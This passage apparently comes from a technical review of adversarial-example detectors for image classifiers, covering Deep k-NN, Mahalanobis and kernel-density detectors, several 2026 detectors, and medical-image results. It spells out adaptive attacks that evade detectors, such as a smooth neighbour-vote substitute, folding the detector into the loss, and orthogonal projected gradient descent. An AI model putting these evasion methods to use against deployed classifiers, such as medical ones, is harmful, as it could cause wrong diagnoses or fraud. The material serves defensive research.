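The method adds a neighbour search to a network that someone has already trained, and leaves the network itself unchanged.

1. Run every training image through the network and store its activations at each layer, along with its label.
2. For a new input x, find the k training images with the most similar activations at each layer.
3. For each class j, count the neighbours across all layers whose label is not j. This count is the nonconformity α(x, j).
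4. Calculate the same count for a calibration set, which consists of labelled images held out from training, using each image's true label.
5. Compare the two:

p(x, j) = share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least α(x, j)

The method outputs the class with the largest p, and that p is the prediction's credibility. It also outputs a "confidence", which is 1 minus the second-largest p.

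Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat until the network labels it "dog", and the method finds five neighbours at each of three layers. The neighbours are four cats and a dog at the first layer, two cats and three dogs at the second, and five dogs at the third. The number of neighbours outside the class is six for "dog" (4 + 2 + 0), nine for "cat" (1 + 3 + 5), and fifteen for any other class.

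Suppose also that the calibration set has twenty images. Eleven have no disagreeing neighbours, four have one, two have two, and the last three have four, seven and ten. Two of the twenty have at least six disagreeing neighbours, so p is 0.10 for "dog". Only one has at least nine, so p is 0.05 for "cat". The method answers "dog" with a credibility of 0.10 and a confidence of 0.95. The high confidence means only that no other label fits well, which can be true even when the chosen label fits badly. An ordinary picture of a dog with one wolf among its fifteen neighbours would have a credibility of 0.45, and one with only dogs would have 1.

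An operator can reject every input whose credibility falls below a threshold. A threshold of 0.1 should reject at most about 10% of normal inputs, because a normal input is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of calibration images. There is no similar limit on how many adversarial examples are accepted, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs the way the calibration images were chosen.

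### Results against attackers who ignored it

Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and calibration sets of 750 or 850 images. They tested the method on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. The table compares its accuracy with that of the network alone. The attacks targeted the network and did not account for the neighbour search.

| Dataset | Classifier | No attack | Fast gradient | Iterated | Carlini-Wagner |
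|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Network | 99.2% | 27.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| MNIST | Deep k-NN | 99.1% | 54.9% | 16.8% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | Network | 90.6% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| SVHN | Deep k-NN | 90.9% | 28.6% | 17.9% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | Network | 93.4% | 12.3% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| GTSRB | Deep k-NN | 93.6% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 74.5% |

The method often recovered the right label because the early layers still placed an adversarial example among images of its true class. It recovered the label far more often for the Carlini-Wagner attack than for the iterated attack. The Carlini-Wagner examples were only barely misclassified because they were generated with an attack confidence of κ = 0, the setting that also made the LID detector look more effective than it was.

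Most of the remaining wrong answers had low credibility, so a threshold could have caught many of them. Credibility also dropped for inputs that were not designed as attacks. When the MNIST network received letters instead of digits, its own average confidence was 33%, while average credibility was 6%.

In a later article, *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst present credibility as a better measure of uncertainty, which may help to separate normal inputs from others. They say they do not claim that the underlying network has become robust.

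### Variants

Later detectors combined the neighbour search with other information. *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) added influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on an input would change if a given training image had counted for less in training. The training images that help most with a normal input tend to be among its nearest neighbours inside the network, but this match is weaker for adversarial examples. The detector learns to recognise the mismatch from known attacks, so it is partly tuned to them.

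Dubey and colleagues (2019) used a larger image database, searching more than a billion images for those most similar to the input and averaging the network's outputs for these neighbours to get an answer. They found the method effective when the attacker had no access to the database, and also described attacks that could defeat it.

The latent neighbourhood graph method, from 2021, links an input to nearby stored examples and uses a second neural network to classify the resulting graph as normal or adversarial. The stored examples include both normal and adversarial ones, so the defender has to choose which attacks to include.

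Another detector adapts the idea of an "applicability domain" from drug screening, where it means the range of compounds similar enough to a model's training data for chemists to trust the model's predictions. It checks, in three stages, whether an input lies within the range of the training data for its predicted class, whether it is close enough to its neighbours in that class, and whether the labels of nearby images support the prediction. The detector needs only normal training data. The papers on this detector and the latent neighbourhood graph both report success in "white-box" tests, but that term does not always mean that the attacker knows about the detector.

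### A smooth substitute for the neighbour search

Papernot and McDaniel tried an adaptive attack. For each input, they found the training image from another class with the most similar first-layer activations and used it as a guide. They altered the input to bring its first-layer activations closer to the guide's, expecting the activations at later layers to move closer too. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3, and on 70.0% of SVHN images with perturbations of up to 0.1. They noted that many of the altered images were ambiguous to people too.

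The attacker only needs enough neighbours from the wrong class, which is easier than copying one guide image. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, designed an attack for this easier task. Each training image is either among the k nearest neighbours or not, so a small change to the input usually leaves the list of neighbours unchanged. The gradient is then zero and gives the attacker no direction.

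They replaced this abrupt rule with a smooth one. Let η be the typical distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbour. A training image at distance d from the input gets a vote if d is below η. The attack replaces this yes-or-no rule with

s(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4 · (d − η)))

which is close to 0 for an image well inside the voting distance and close to 1 for one well outside it. If η is 1, an image at distance 1.5 has a value of 0.88, and one at distance 0.5 has a value of 0.12. Between these two distances the value changes smoothly, so its gradient shows the attacker which way to move the input.

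The attack picks 75 training images from a nearby wrong class and adds up s(d) for all of them at every layer. Gradient descent then lowers this total while keeping the change to the input small. The smooth rule only guides the search, and the attacker still checks whether the altered image fools the real Deep k-NN.

On MNIST, this attack reduced the accuracy of Deep k-NN from 98.83% to 0%, with an average L2 change of 2.16, about the same distance as turning five black pixels white. The older guide-image attack left 16% accuracy despite a larger average change of 3.46. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.2, the new attack cut accuracy to 17.44%, compared with 88.91% for the old one. At 0.3, accuracy fell to zero.

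### Whether credibility still helps

Papernot and Frosst objected that these results are not enough to judge Deep k-NN, because an attacker's examples must also have high credibility. They pointed out that most of the new adversarial examples had low credibility and that some had become ambiguous, such as a 3 with its loops closed to resemble an 8.

The first objection is fair, but Sitawarin and Wagner found that rejecting inputs with a credibility below 0.1 would lower accuracy on normal MNIST images to 91.15%. Even with that threshold, 28% of their adversarial examples would pass at an L-infinity budget of 0.2, and 43% at 0.3. Their attack did not try to raise credibility.

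Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, presented a stronger attack that took credibility into account. When the attack only had to cause an error, the average L2 change was 1.75. The average rose to 3.39 when at least about 98% of the neighbours had to come from the wrong class, which gave a credibility of at least 0.275, and to 4.03 when the credibility had to be 1. Changes of this size were clearly visible and contained features of the wrong digit. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that credibility might be a good filter for L2 attacks on MNIST, but warned that a better attack could prove otherwise.

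This is the best evidence for Deep k-NN under adaptive attack, but it applies at a threshold that few operators could accept. By definition, an adversarial example with a credibility of 0.275 fits its false label at least as well as about 27% of the calibration images fit their true labels, so a threshold that high would reject roughly a quarter of normal digits. At a more practical threshold, an attacker could probably succeed with a change smaller than 3.39.

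### Sitawarin and Wagner's own defence

The attackers, Sitawarin and Wagner, also thought that neighbour search could work as a defence. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), they searched for neighbours at only one layer and let those neighbours vote on the answer. They tried this with several kinds of network, because a network's activations determine which images count as neighbours.

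On MNIST, their most robust network was an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images without labels. Fooling the defence built on it took an average L2 change of 3.07, but the defence's accuracy on normal images was 95.1%, which is low for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they used an adversarially trained network. Fooling this defence took an average L2 change of 2.30, compared with 1.24 for the same network without the neighbour search, and accuracy on normal images fell only from 80.5% to 79.5%. They tested both defences with a simplified version of their own 2019 attack.

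Sitawarin and Wagner found that one of their own results was misleading. An MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks appeared very robust, but an attack that used only the predicted labels, without gradients, succeeded with an average change of about 2.0 on the first hundred images. They found no such discrepancy for the autoencoder or for a network trained against L2 attacks.

Their stronger 2020 attack reduced the apparent robustness of several neighbour-based defences. The smooth rule in the 2019 attack used a fixed set of training images and a fixed voting distance, which both become outdated as the attack changes the input. The 2020 attack updates both every few steps. It also tries starting from images of the wrong class, which helps it avoid getting stuck. Fixed neighbours had also weakened Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack on LID.

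The table gives the average L2 change each attack needed on MNIST. The figures for the two networks without a neighbour search come from the Carlini-Wagner attack. "Adversarial" means the underlying network had adversarial training.

| Defence | Accuracy on normal images | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 98.8% | – | 1.40 |
| Network alone, adversarial | 96.5% | – | 2.83 |
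| Neighbour search on pixels | 96.7% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| Deep k-NN | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Deep k-NN, adversarial | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| One-layer search | 99.1% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| One-layer search, adversarial | 98.7% | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Dubey's method | 98.4% | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Dubey's method, adversarial | 96.8% | 2.70 | 2.40 |

A one-layer neighbour search appeared to make the adversarially trained network slightly more robust under the older attack, but the newer attack fooled the combination with a smaller change to the image than it needed to fool the network alone. No neighbour-based defence in the comparison was more robust than adversarial training alone, although adding a neighbour search raised accuracy on normal images.

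The true figures may be lower still, because these attacks can miss the smallest change that causes an error. An exact method can find that change when the search uses a single neighbour. In a test with only two digits, the smallest change averaged 2.48, compared with 2.75 for the 2020 attack and 3.43 for the 2019 attack. The exact method took about 30 hours, while the 2020 attack took about 5 minutes.

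The comparison leaves some earlier claims unsettled. It did not include the autoencoder, and the one-layer defence used 5 neighbours instead of 75. Sitawarin and Wagner built their own version of Dubey's method for MNIST. It did poorly, but they say this does not show that the original, which has a huge image database, would fail on ImageNet.

They did not repeat the CIFAR-10 test either. On MNIST, the new attack lowered the figures for one-layer search by 22% to 28%. If the CIFAR-10 figure fell by as much, it would be about 1.7, still above the 1.24 for the network alone. The advantage might therefore be real, but this is a guess from a much simpler dataset. Even under the older attack, the CIFAR-10 defence kept only 74.5% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, about 13 points below the leading model on RobustBench.

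A search with one neighbour can also guarantee that small changes to an input won't alter the answer. Suppose the nearest training image of the correct class is at distance 2 from an input, and the nearest image of any other class is at distance 5. Moving the input by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so no change smaller than 1.5 can make an image of another class the nearest one. The same argument works inside a network if the network never moves two inputs farther apart than they were. With such a network, Sitawarin and Wagner could guarantee for 80% of MNIST test images that no L2 change below 0.5 would alter the answer. For changes below 1, the share fell to 36%.

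### Recent tests

MeetSafe, a detector from 2025, selects the hidden features that differ most between normal and adversarial inputs and uses them to measure how sparse the data around an input are. Its designers report that it detected 74% of adversarial examples from an adaptive attack they devised themselves. That is much better than the LID detector did against high-confidence examples, but MeetSafe still missed about a quarter.

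Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested four detectors on images with large, visible changes that left the model's original, correct answer intact, almost the opposite of ordinary adversarial examples. The detector tests used changes with an L2 distance of about 12 on CIFAR-10. At that size, five volunteers recognised only about 9% of the images, while the model still gave the original label every time. These inputs test whether a detector flags an image that no longer looks like its class.

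Only one of the four detectors searches for nearest neighbours, comparing activations by the angle between them. The other three measure the Mahalanobis distance, which is an input's distance from a class average, adjusted for the spread of the data. Two of these examine the last hidden layer, and the third examines an earlier one. Borji set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of normal images.

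| Images | Last layer, shared spread | Last layer, spread per class | Earlier layer | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Altered without regard to detectors | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Altered to evade the first detector | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Altered to evade the first and third | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An attacker can evade a distance detector by adding the Mahalanobis distance to the loss and minimising both. The distance changes smoothly with the input, so the attacker doesn't need a substitute for it. A very small weight on the distance was enough to reduce detection from 100% to 0%, without changing the model's answer or making the alteration smaller.

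All three distance detectors therefore failed against an attacker who could differentiate them. The nearest-neighbour detector had already missed every altered image before anyone tried to evade it, because the images' activations still pointed in nearly the same direction as those of normal training images. Its result therefore doesn't show how hard a working version would be to evade. The test also gave the attacker more freedom than usual, since it set a minimum size for the change instead of a maximum. An attacker limited to small changes might find evasion harder.

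### A detector that flagged almost everything

In an earlier version of the test, the detector with a separate spread for each class flagged 100% of the altered images, however strongly the adaptive attack was set to evade it, but it also flagged 77% of normal images it had not learned from. Borji had set its threshold using the same images from which it had learned each class's average and spread.

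The detector had overfitted its training images. Estimating a separate spread for each class requires many more parameters than estimating a shared one, and there are fewer images for each estimate. The training images then seem closer to their class than new images do, so a threshold that only 5% of them exceed may be far too low for new images. Once Borji set the threshold on held-out images, the false positive rate fell to 4% and the adaptive attack evaded the detector every time.

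A false positive rate is therefore informative only if it is measured on images that were not used to build the detector. Deep k-NN avoids this mistake by comparing inputs with a held-out calibration set.

### What the stored data contribute

These methods depend on task data to different degrees. Deep k-NN needs the activations and labels of its whole training set, plus the calibration images. Cohen's detector and the latent neighbourhood graph also need adversarial examples. The Mahalanobis detectors keep only averages and spreads. Like the LID detector, these methods are all general-purpose defences because none uses knowledge of what the images show, though each is fitted to one dataset.

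The clearest evidence that stored images can help comes from the neighbour search on raw MNIST pixels, which uses no neural network. Fooling it took an average change of 2.19, compared with 1.40 for an ordinary network. Pixel distances are unusually meaningful on MNIST because the digits are centred and have plain backgrounds. On CIFAR-10, stored images could not make up for a network without adversarial training, whose activations an attacker could easily move. Adding a neighbour search reduced the average change needed to fool the network from 0.21 to 0.14, although the two figures come from different attacks.

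Keeping the stored data secret may not help much either. Borji tested the altered images on a second Mahalanobis detector fitted to different data, and they evaded it as completely as the first. An attacker may therefore need only similar data and knowledge of the detector's type. Neighbour searches might be less predictable, and Dubey's defence worked better when attackers lacked its database. But a database of a billion images would be a poor secret to rely on, since its owner could not easily replace it after a leak.

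## Other detectors against attackers who know them

The neighbour-based detectors at first looked stronger than they were because an input's list of neighbours changes abruptly, which weakened the first adaptive attacks. That problem was specific to them, but their eventual failure may have a more common cause. Any detector measures some property that adversarial examples usually have, and an attacker who knows the property can search for adversarial examples without it. Attacks on detectors that don't use neighbours can test this explanation.

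### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three use a neural network to recognise adversarial examples, three use principal component analysis, and two compare statistical distributions. Of the remaining two, one blurs the image and the other randomly switches off parts of the network.

Each detector could face an oblivious attacker, who doesn't know the detector is there, one with full knowledge of it, and one who had to attack a copy trained on separate data. Attacking a copy is worth testing only if the detector stops the oblivious attacker but not the fully informed one. Otherwise, either the oblivious attack works and no copy is needed, or full knowledge isn't enough and partial knowledge won't be either.

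Any number in the last column of the table is the average L2 change needed to fool the classifier and evade the detector. Without a detector, the average was 2.05 on MNIST.

| Detector | Method | Oblivious attacker | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse, retraining | Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | 2.26 on MNIST |
| Gong | Second network applied to the image | Caught 98% on MNIST | 2.31 on MNIST |
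| Metzen | Second network applied to inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | 0.227 on CIFAR-10, up from 0.169 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | Weight on the last principal components | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded by changing only the first components |
| Bhagoji | Classifier uses only the first components | – | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
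| Li, inner layers | Principal components of inner layers | First stage caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false positives | Not needed |
| Grosse, distribution test | Compares a set of images with normal ones | Missed sets of 100 images | Not needed |
| Feinman, kernel density | Density of similar training images | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | 3.81 on MNIST |
| Feinman, uncertainty | Variation when random units are off | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 3.68 on MNIST, 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
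| Li, blurring | Averages each 3 × 3 block of pixels | Stopped 80% of low-confidence examples on MNIST | No increase |

No detector stopped the attacker with full knowledge, and on CIFAR-10 the altered images still looked the same as the originals. The detectors that relied on a neural network did worst. Carlini and Wagner thought this made sense because an attacker who can fool one network can probably fool a second one too.

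Bhagoji's result also shows why a defence should be compared with the right baseline. A simple network was nearly three times as hard to fool when it used only 25 principal components instead of all 784. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was even harder to fool, and more accurate.

### Putting the detector into the attack's loss

To attack Gong's detector, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a single function that has one extra class, "adversarial". If D is the detector's raw score, which is positive when it flags an input, the extra class scores

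(D + 1) × (highest score of any ordinary class)

The "adversarial" class scores higher than every ordinary class exactly when D is positive. Making a chosen wrong class score highest therefore also evades the detector, so the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack can run unchanged on the merged function, and it succeeded every time. The multiplication keeps the detector's output on a similar scale to the class scores. If one part of the loss varied by several orders of magnitude, no single constant could balance the size of the change to the input against the attack's success.

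The uncertainty detector caused this problem because it works from the network's probabilities rather than its raw scores. The merged function failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples, so the defence would have seemed fairly robust if the evaluation had stopped there. Carlini and Wagner then sampled several versions of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and searched for an image that all of them put in the same wrong class. Such an image produces little variation, so the detector classifies it as normal. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

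For kernel density, they added a penalty to the loss:

max(−log density(x′) − m, 0)

Here m is the median of −log density over the training images, so the penalty disappears once the altered image has a higher density than half of them. The attack first found an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it until the penalty disappeared. On MNIST, the average change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. The attack needed only 100 random training images to estimate density. Keeping the stored images secret did not help, since an attacker with only 5% of the data succeeded with changes of the same size when the defender used the other 95%.

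### Success on MNIST and failure on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, kernel density failed even against the oblivious attacker. In 80% of cases, the adversarial example had a higher density than the image it came from. Carlini and Wagner consider kernel density effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses a network's features. They think this is why it did so much better on MNIST, where neighbour search works unusually well even on raw pixels.

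Several other detectors did worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The methods of Grosse and Gong caught about 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they caught 70% with a false positive rate of 40%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector had depended on MNIST's blank borders. The uncertainty detector, by contrast, caught more examples on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it increased the change that an informed attacker needed about fivefold, compared with less than twofold on MNIST, but the larger changes on CIFAR-10 were still imperceptible.

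These results are awkward for both sides of the dispute. Supporters of general-purpose defences can't treat success on one dataset as evidence that a method works on others. Kernel density did make digits harder to attack, so supporters of task-specific defences could argue that a digit reader could reasonably use it. But it was not designed around a fact about digits, and only a test on a second dataset revealed how much its success depended on them.

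Two tests on the same dataset can also give different results. Ma's group later measured an AUC of 91% for kernel density against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. Differences in the network or the attack's settings may explain the gap.

### Fooling two models with one change

An attacker who faces a detector has to find an image x′ that meets three conditions:

- x′ stays within the perturbation budget;
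- the classifier gives x′ the target class;
- the detector's score g(x′) is below its threshold.

The attack can easily enforce the first condition by clipping the image back into the budget after every step. The other two conditions depend on complicated functions and have no similar shortcut. An attacker who faces only a classifier can avoid this difficulty by making the wrong answer as strong as possible within the budget, but when there is also a detector, one complicated condition always remains.

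Most earlier attacks handled this by minimising a weighted sum:

classifier's loss for the target class + λ · g(x′)

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this often fails. If λ is too small, the image fools the classifier but the detector flags it, and if λ is too large, the image looks extremely normal to the detector but the classifier still labels it correctly. Either way, the attack uses up its budget on a condition it has already met, which they call "perturbation waste". A λ that suits the start of the search may also be wrong by the end.

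Their first solution is to work on one condition at a time. Each step reduces only the classifier's loss if the classifier doesn't give the target class, and only the detector's score if it does. However, the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step can undo the one before.

Orthogonal projected gradient descent, their second solution, removes the part of each step that would interfere with the other condition. Let a be the direction that reduces the classifier's loss fastest and b the direction that reduces the detector's score fastest, both of length 1. A step on the classifier then follows

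a − (a · b) b

For example, take a = (1, 0) and b = (−0.8, 0.6). A full step along a would raise the detector's score by 80% of the amount that a full step along b would lower it. The corrected direction is (0.36, 0.48), which is at right angles to b. It makes only 36% as much progress against the classifier, but it leaves the detector's score almost unchanged as long as the step is small. If a and b were exactly opposite, the corrected step would be zero, but in an image with thousands of pixel values there is usually some other direction to take.

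### Four more broken detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues used their attacks on four published detectors that nobody had broken. One of them, the Honeypot defence, trains the classifier to respond strongly to planted patterns of small squares. Its designers expected attacks to find these patterns easily, which would leave a recognisable signature in the network's activations. The defence worked as intended against the fast gradient sign method, with an AUC of 99.4%.

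An attacker who knows about the signature can avoid it. The table shows how often the new attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen wrong class and the detector did not flag the image.

| Attack | L-infinity budget | Success at 5% false positives | Success at 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot designers' own test | 0.01 | 2% | – |
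| One condition at a time | 0.01 | 99.8% | 50.5% |
| Orthogonal | 0.01 | 100% | 93% |
| One condition at a time | 0.031 | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Orthogonal | 0.031 | 100% | 92% |

The paper's text gives an even higher figure, above 99.9% at a 50% false positive rate, which doesn't match its table. The difference hardly matters in practice, since no operator would accept a detector that rejects half of all normal images. The Honeypot designers confirmed that the adversarial examples evaded their defence.

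The other three detectors use the activations of a network's dense layers, the sensitivity of its decisions, and statistical traces like those used to detect messages hidden in images. Bryniarski and colleagues report that their attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% for all four defences while keeping the detector's AUC below 50%, so none of the four signals is a necessary feature of adversarial examples.

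A defender can respond by training the detector on such attacks. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, leave the classifier unchanged and use both of the new attacks to generate training examples designed to fool the classifier and the detector together. They report that this made six detector architectures significantly better at catching adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet. The classifier's accuracy on normal images doesn't fall, though the detector may wrongly flag some of them. Because the method is adversarial training applied to the detector, its protection may likewise depend on which attacks are used in training.

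### Detectors from 2026

Four detectors from 2026 show how much testing has improved. All are general-purpose, since none uses facts about what an input depicts. The results below come from the detectors' own designers, and outsiders' findings can differ greatly from such results, as they did for the Honeypot defence.

*A graph of the whole computation.* *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida et al., 2026) builds a graph of which parts of a network respond strongly to an input and how the network's weights connect them. A second neural network then classifies the graph as normal or adversarial. On CIFAR-10, this detector had an AUC above 99% for each of six attacks when trained and tested on the same attack. Its AUC was about as high when it was trained on attacks that used the classifier's gradients and tested on attacks that did not, or the reverse.

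These tests were easy for the detector. The perturbation budget was up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 0.031, and larger changes may leave clearer traces. More importantly, Ben Hmida and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack. They acknowledge this and call it a crucial next step. Much of the graph consists of averages and sizes of activations, which change smoothly with the input, so an attacker could probably include the detector in the attack's loss. The test of unfamiliar attacks may also have used only about 60 images per attack, judging by its percentages. Speed is another obstacle, since the detector took 16 to 21 seconds per image in the paper's measurements, although the paper gives 15 to 25 milliseconds elsewhere.

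*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) returns to the idea behind Grosse's distribution test, which checks whether a whole batch of inputs, rather than a single one, differs from normal data. It compares the batch with normal images by how widely their features spread and how much each image's features vary when random noise is added. To set the threshold, it mixes the two groups, reshuffles them many times and recalculates the difference each time. It flags the batch if the real difference exceeds 95% of the reshuffled ones. This limits false alarms to 5% of normal batches if normal data haven't changed, but a harmless change in the incoming images can also set off the alarm.

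The adaptive attack used projected gradient descent to raise the classifier's loss while lowering the detector's statistic, with a budget of 4 grey levels on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of adversarial batches each test flagged.

| Test | Batch of 10, no adaptation | Batch of 10, adaptive | Batch of 50, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise only | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
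| Both | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

The combined test resisted attack much better than either part alone. This may be because it is hard to hide both signals at once, but the attack also had to balance two goals, and earlier attacks wasted their budget doing that.

An attacker can also evade the test by sending fewer adversarial images. The combined test flagged only 35% of batches in which 10 of the 50 images were adversarial, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector. Someone who needs a single altered image to get through could hide it among 49 normal ones. Batch testing is therefore better for detecting a sustained attack than for deciding whether to trust one input.

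*Moving a detector to another network.* Detectors that use activations usually stop working when the operator replaces the classifier, because the new network represents images differently. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tries to avoid retraining the whole detector. It summarises a network's activations at each of four stages as a list of 128 numbers, and trains a graph network to recognise adversarial patterns in how the lists relate. To move the detector, it keeps the graph network fixed and learns a new conversion from the new classifier's activations to such lists. A small correction, guided by the old classifier's activations for the same image, brings each list closer to those the detector was trained on.

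Their tests covered CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another set of photographs, with three moves of the detector between networks. Without adaptation, the moved detector had an average AUC of 29.9%, well below chance. With the full method, the average was 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. The advantage was largest for a move between different families of network (85.0% against 78.1%), but training from scratch did better when only 1% of the new training data was available. The learned patterns can therefore be reused across networks, but only within the same dataset, and the operator has to keep running the old classifier too.

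All of these figures come from attacks that targeted the classifier and the detector together, which is a stricter test than most detectors get. But the attacks minimised a sum of the two losses with equal, fixed weights, an approach Bryniarski and colleagues had criticised. It seems to have wasted the budget here, since the one-step attack gave the lowest AUC, 83.6%, and the 100-step attack gave the highest, 91.2%. The classifier's loss in both attacks has no upper limit, so a long attack can keep improving its total by making an already wrong answer more certain, even if the detector flags the example. Some of the one-step examples may also have failed to fool the classifier, which would make them look more normal. An orthogonal attack would be a better test.

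*A second network as a check.* Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, start with a copy of the classifier, called the verifier, and train it on images altered to fool both networks. The verifier learns to give these images their true labels. In use, the detector's score is

1 − (the verifier's probability for the class that the classifier chose)

A high score from the verifier marks the classifier's answer as suspect. The method's "signatures" are activation patterns typical of each class. During training, the attack pushes activations toward the target class's signature, so that the verifier trains on more convincing examples.

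With a false positive rate of about 5% and an attack budget of 8 grey levels, adaptive attacks that fooled the classifier also evaded the verifier 57% of the time on CIFAR-10, 56% to 57% on SVHN and 51% on STL-10. Four simpler detectors did worse, missing 97% to 100% of the attacks aimed at them. Three attack procedures gave similar results, which is mildly reassuring, although two ended with the same kind of search.

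Training on adaptive attacks provided nearly all of the protection. Without it, 99.8% of the examples on CIFAR-10 went undetected. The signatures made detection slightly worse, as the verifier missed 57% of the examples on CIFAR-10 when trained with them and 51% when trained without them, but they improved its accuracy on normal images. The verifier is close to a second, adversarially trained classifier used to check the first, which fits Tramèr's 2022 proof that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification.

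Like adversarial training, the detector is also weak against other kinds of change. With an L2 budget of 3.0, 96% of successful attacks evaded it on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10. If the STL-10 images kept their original 96 × 96 pixels, the same budget allowed changes only a third as large per pixel as on the other two datasets, so the lower evasion rate may be due to a weaker attack rather than a stronger detector.

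## Medical images and speech as tests of domain-specific detection

None of the detectors tested so far used knowledge of what their inputs depicted, and most of the tests used small everyday photographs. Tests on medical images and speech help show what a domain can contribute to detection. Researchers ran general-purpose detectors unchanged on medical images and found that some worked almost perfectly. For speech, researchers built a detector that uses the way each moment of a recording depends on the moments around it.

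### Medical classifiers are easy to fool

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, studied how easily attacks fool medical classifiers and how easily detectors catch the attacks. They suggested several motives for such attacks, including insurance fraud and causing a wrong diagnosis. Xingjun Ma had also led the 2018 paper that introduced the LID detector.

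One classifier was trained to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough for a referral in photographs of the retina, another to distinguish chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung from those showing nothing abnormal, and a third to distinguish malignant skin lesions from benign ones. All three were versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The attackers had the classifiers' weights, and any misclassification counted as a success.

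Projected gradient descent with changes of at most one grey level cut accuracy from 91.0% to 0% on the eye images, from 94.0% to 0% on the X-rays and from 87.6% to 0.4% on the skin images. Ma and colleagues cite attacks on natural photographs that often needed changes of more than 8 grey levels, but those attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error when there are many classes. Mahmood and Elhamifar's attack on label hierarchies fooled most natural photographs with changes of about one grey level, so the gap between the domains is probably smaller than the comparison suggests.

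The chest X-ray classifier was also a weak target. Its AUC for telling the two diagnoses apart was only 61%, and its 94% accuracy was probably high mostly because collapsed lungs were rare in the dataset.

Ma and colleagues offer two reasons why medical classifiers might be especially fragile. The first is that biological textures can draw a network's attention to large areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which gives an attacker more places to make effective changes. The second, which they consider more important, is that networks designed to sort photographs into a thousand categories are too complex for a simple medical decision, so small changes to an image can raise their loss sharply. The evidence for both is mostly plots for a few example images.

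### General detectors on medical images

They then tried kernel density, LID and a random forest that works directly on the activations of the second-last dense layer. They trained each detector on examples of the attack it would face. The table shows the AUC in per cent, with the CIFAR-10 results from the 2018 LID paper for comparison. The iterated attack took 40 steps on the medical images and 50 on CIFAR-10.

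| Images | Detector | Fast gradient | Iterated | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | Kernel density | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Eye | LID | 94.20 | 99.63 | 99.20 |
| Eye | Activations | 99.97 | 100.00 | 99.99 |
| Chest | Kernel density | 99.29 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Chest | LID | 78.40 | 96.92 | 96.74 |
| Chest | Activations | 99.97 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Skin | Kernel density | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
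| Skin | LID | 64.83 | 95.37 | 95.90 |
| Skin | Activations | 98.65 | 99.77 | 99.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | Kernel density | 64.92 | 98.70 | 91.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 82.38 | 99.78 | 98.94 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are much easier to detect in medical images than in natural ones. The table supports this for kernel density, whose AUC against the fast gradient method was at least 34 points higher on every medical dataset than on CIFAR-10. But LID did worse on the X-rays and skin images than on CIFAR-10 against all three attacks. Its lowest score was on skin images attacked with the fast gradient method, possibly because about a third of those the classifier had got right were still classified correctly after the attack, and LID may not distinguish such images from normal ones. The two papers also used different networks and budgets, so small gaps between their results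 mean little.

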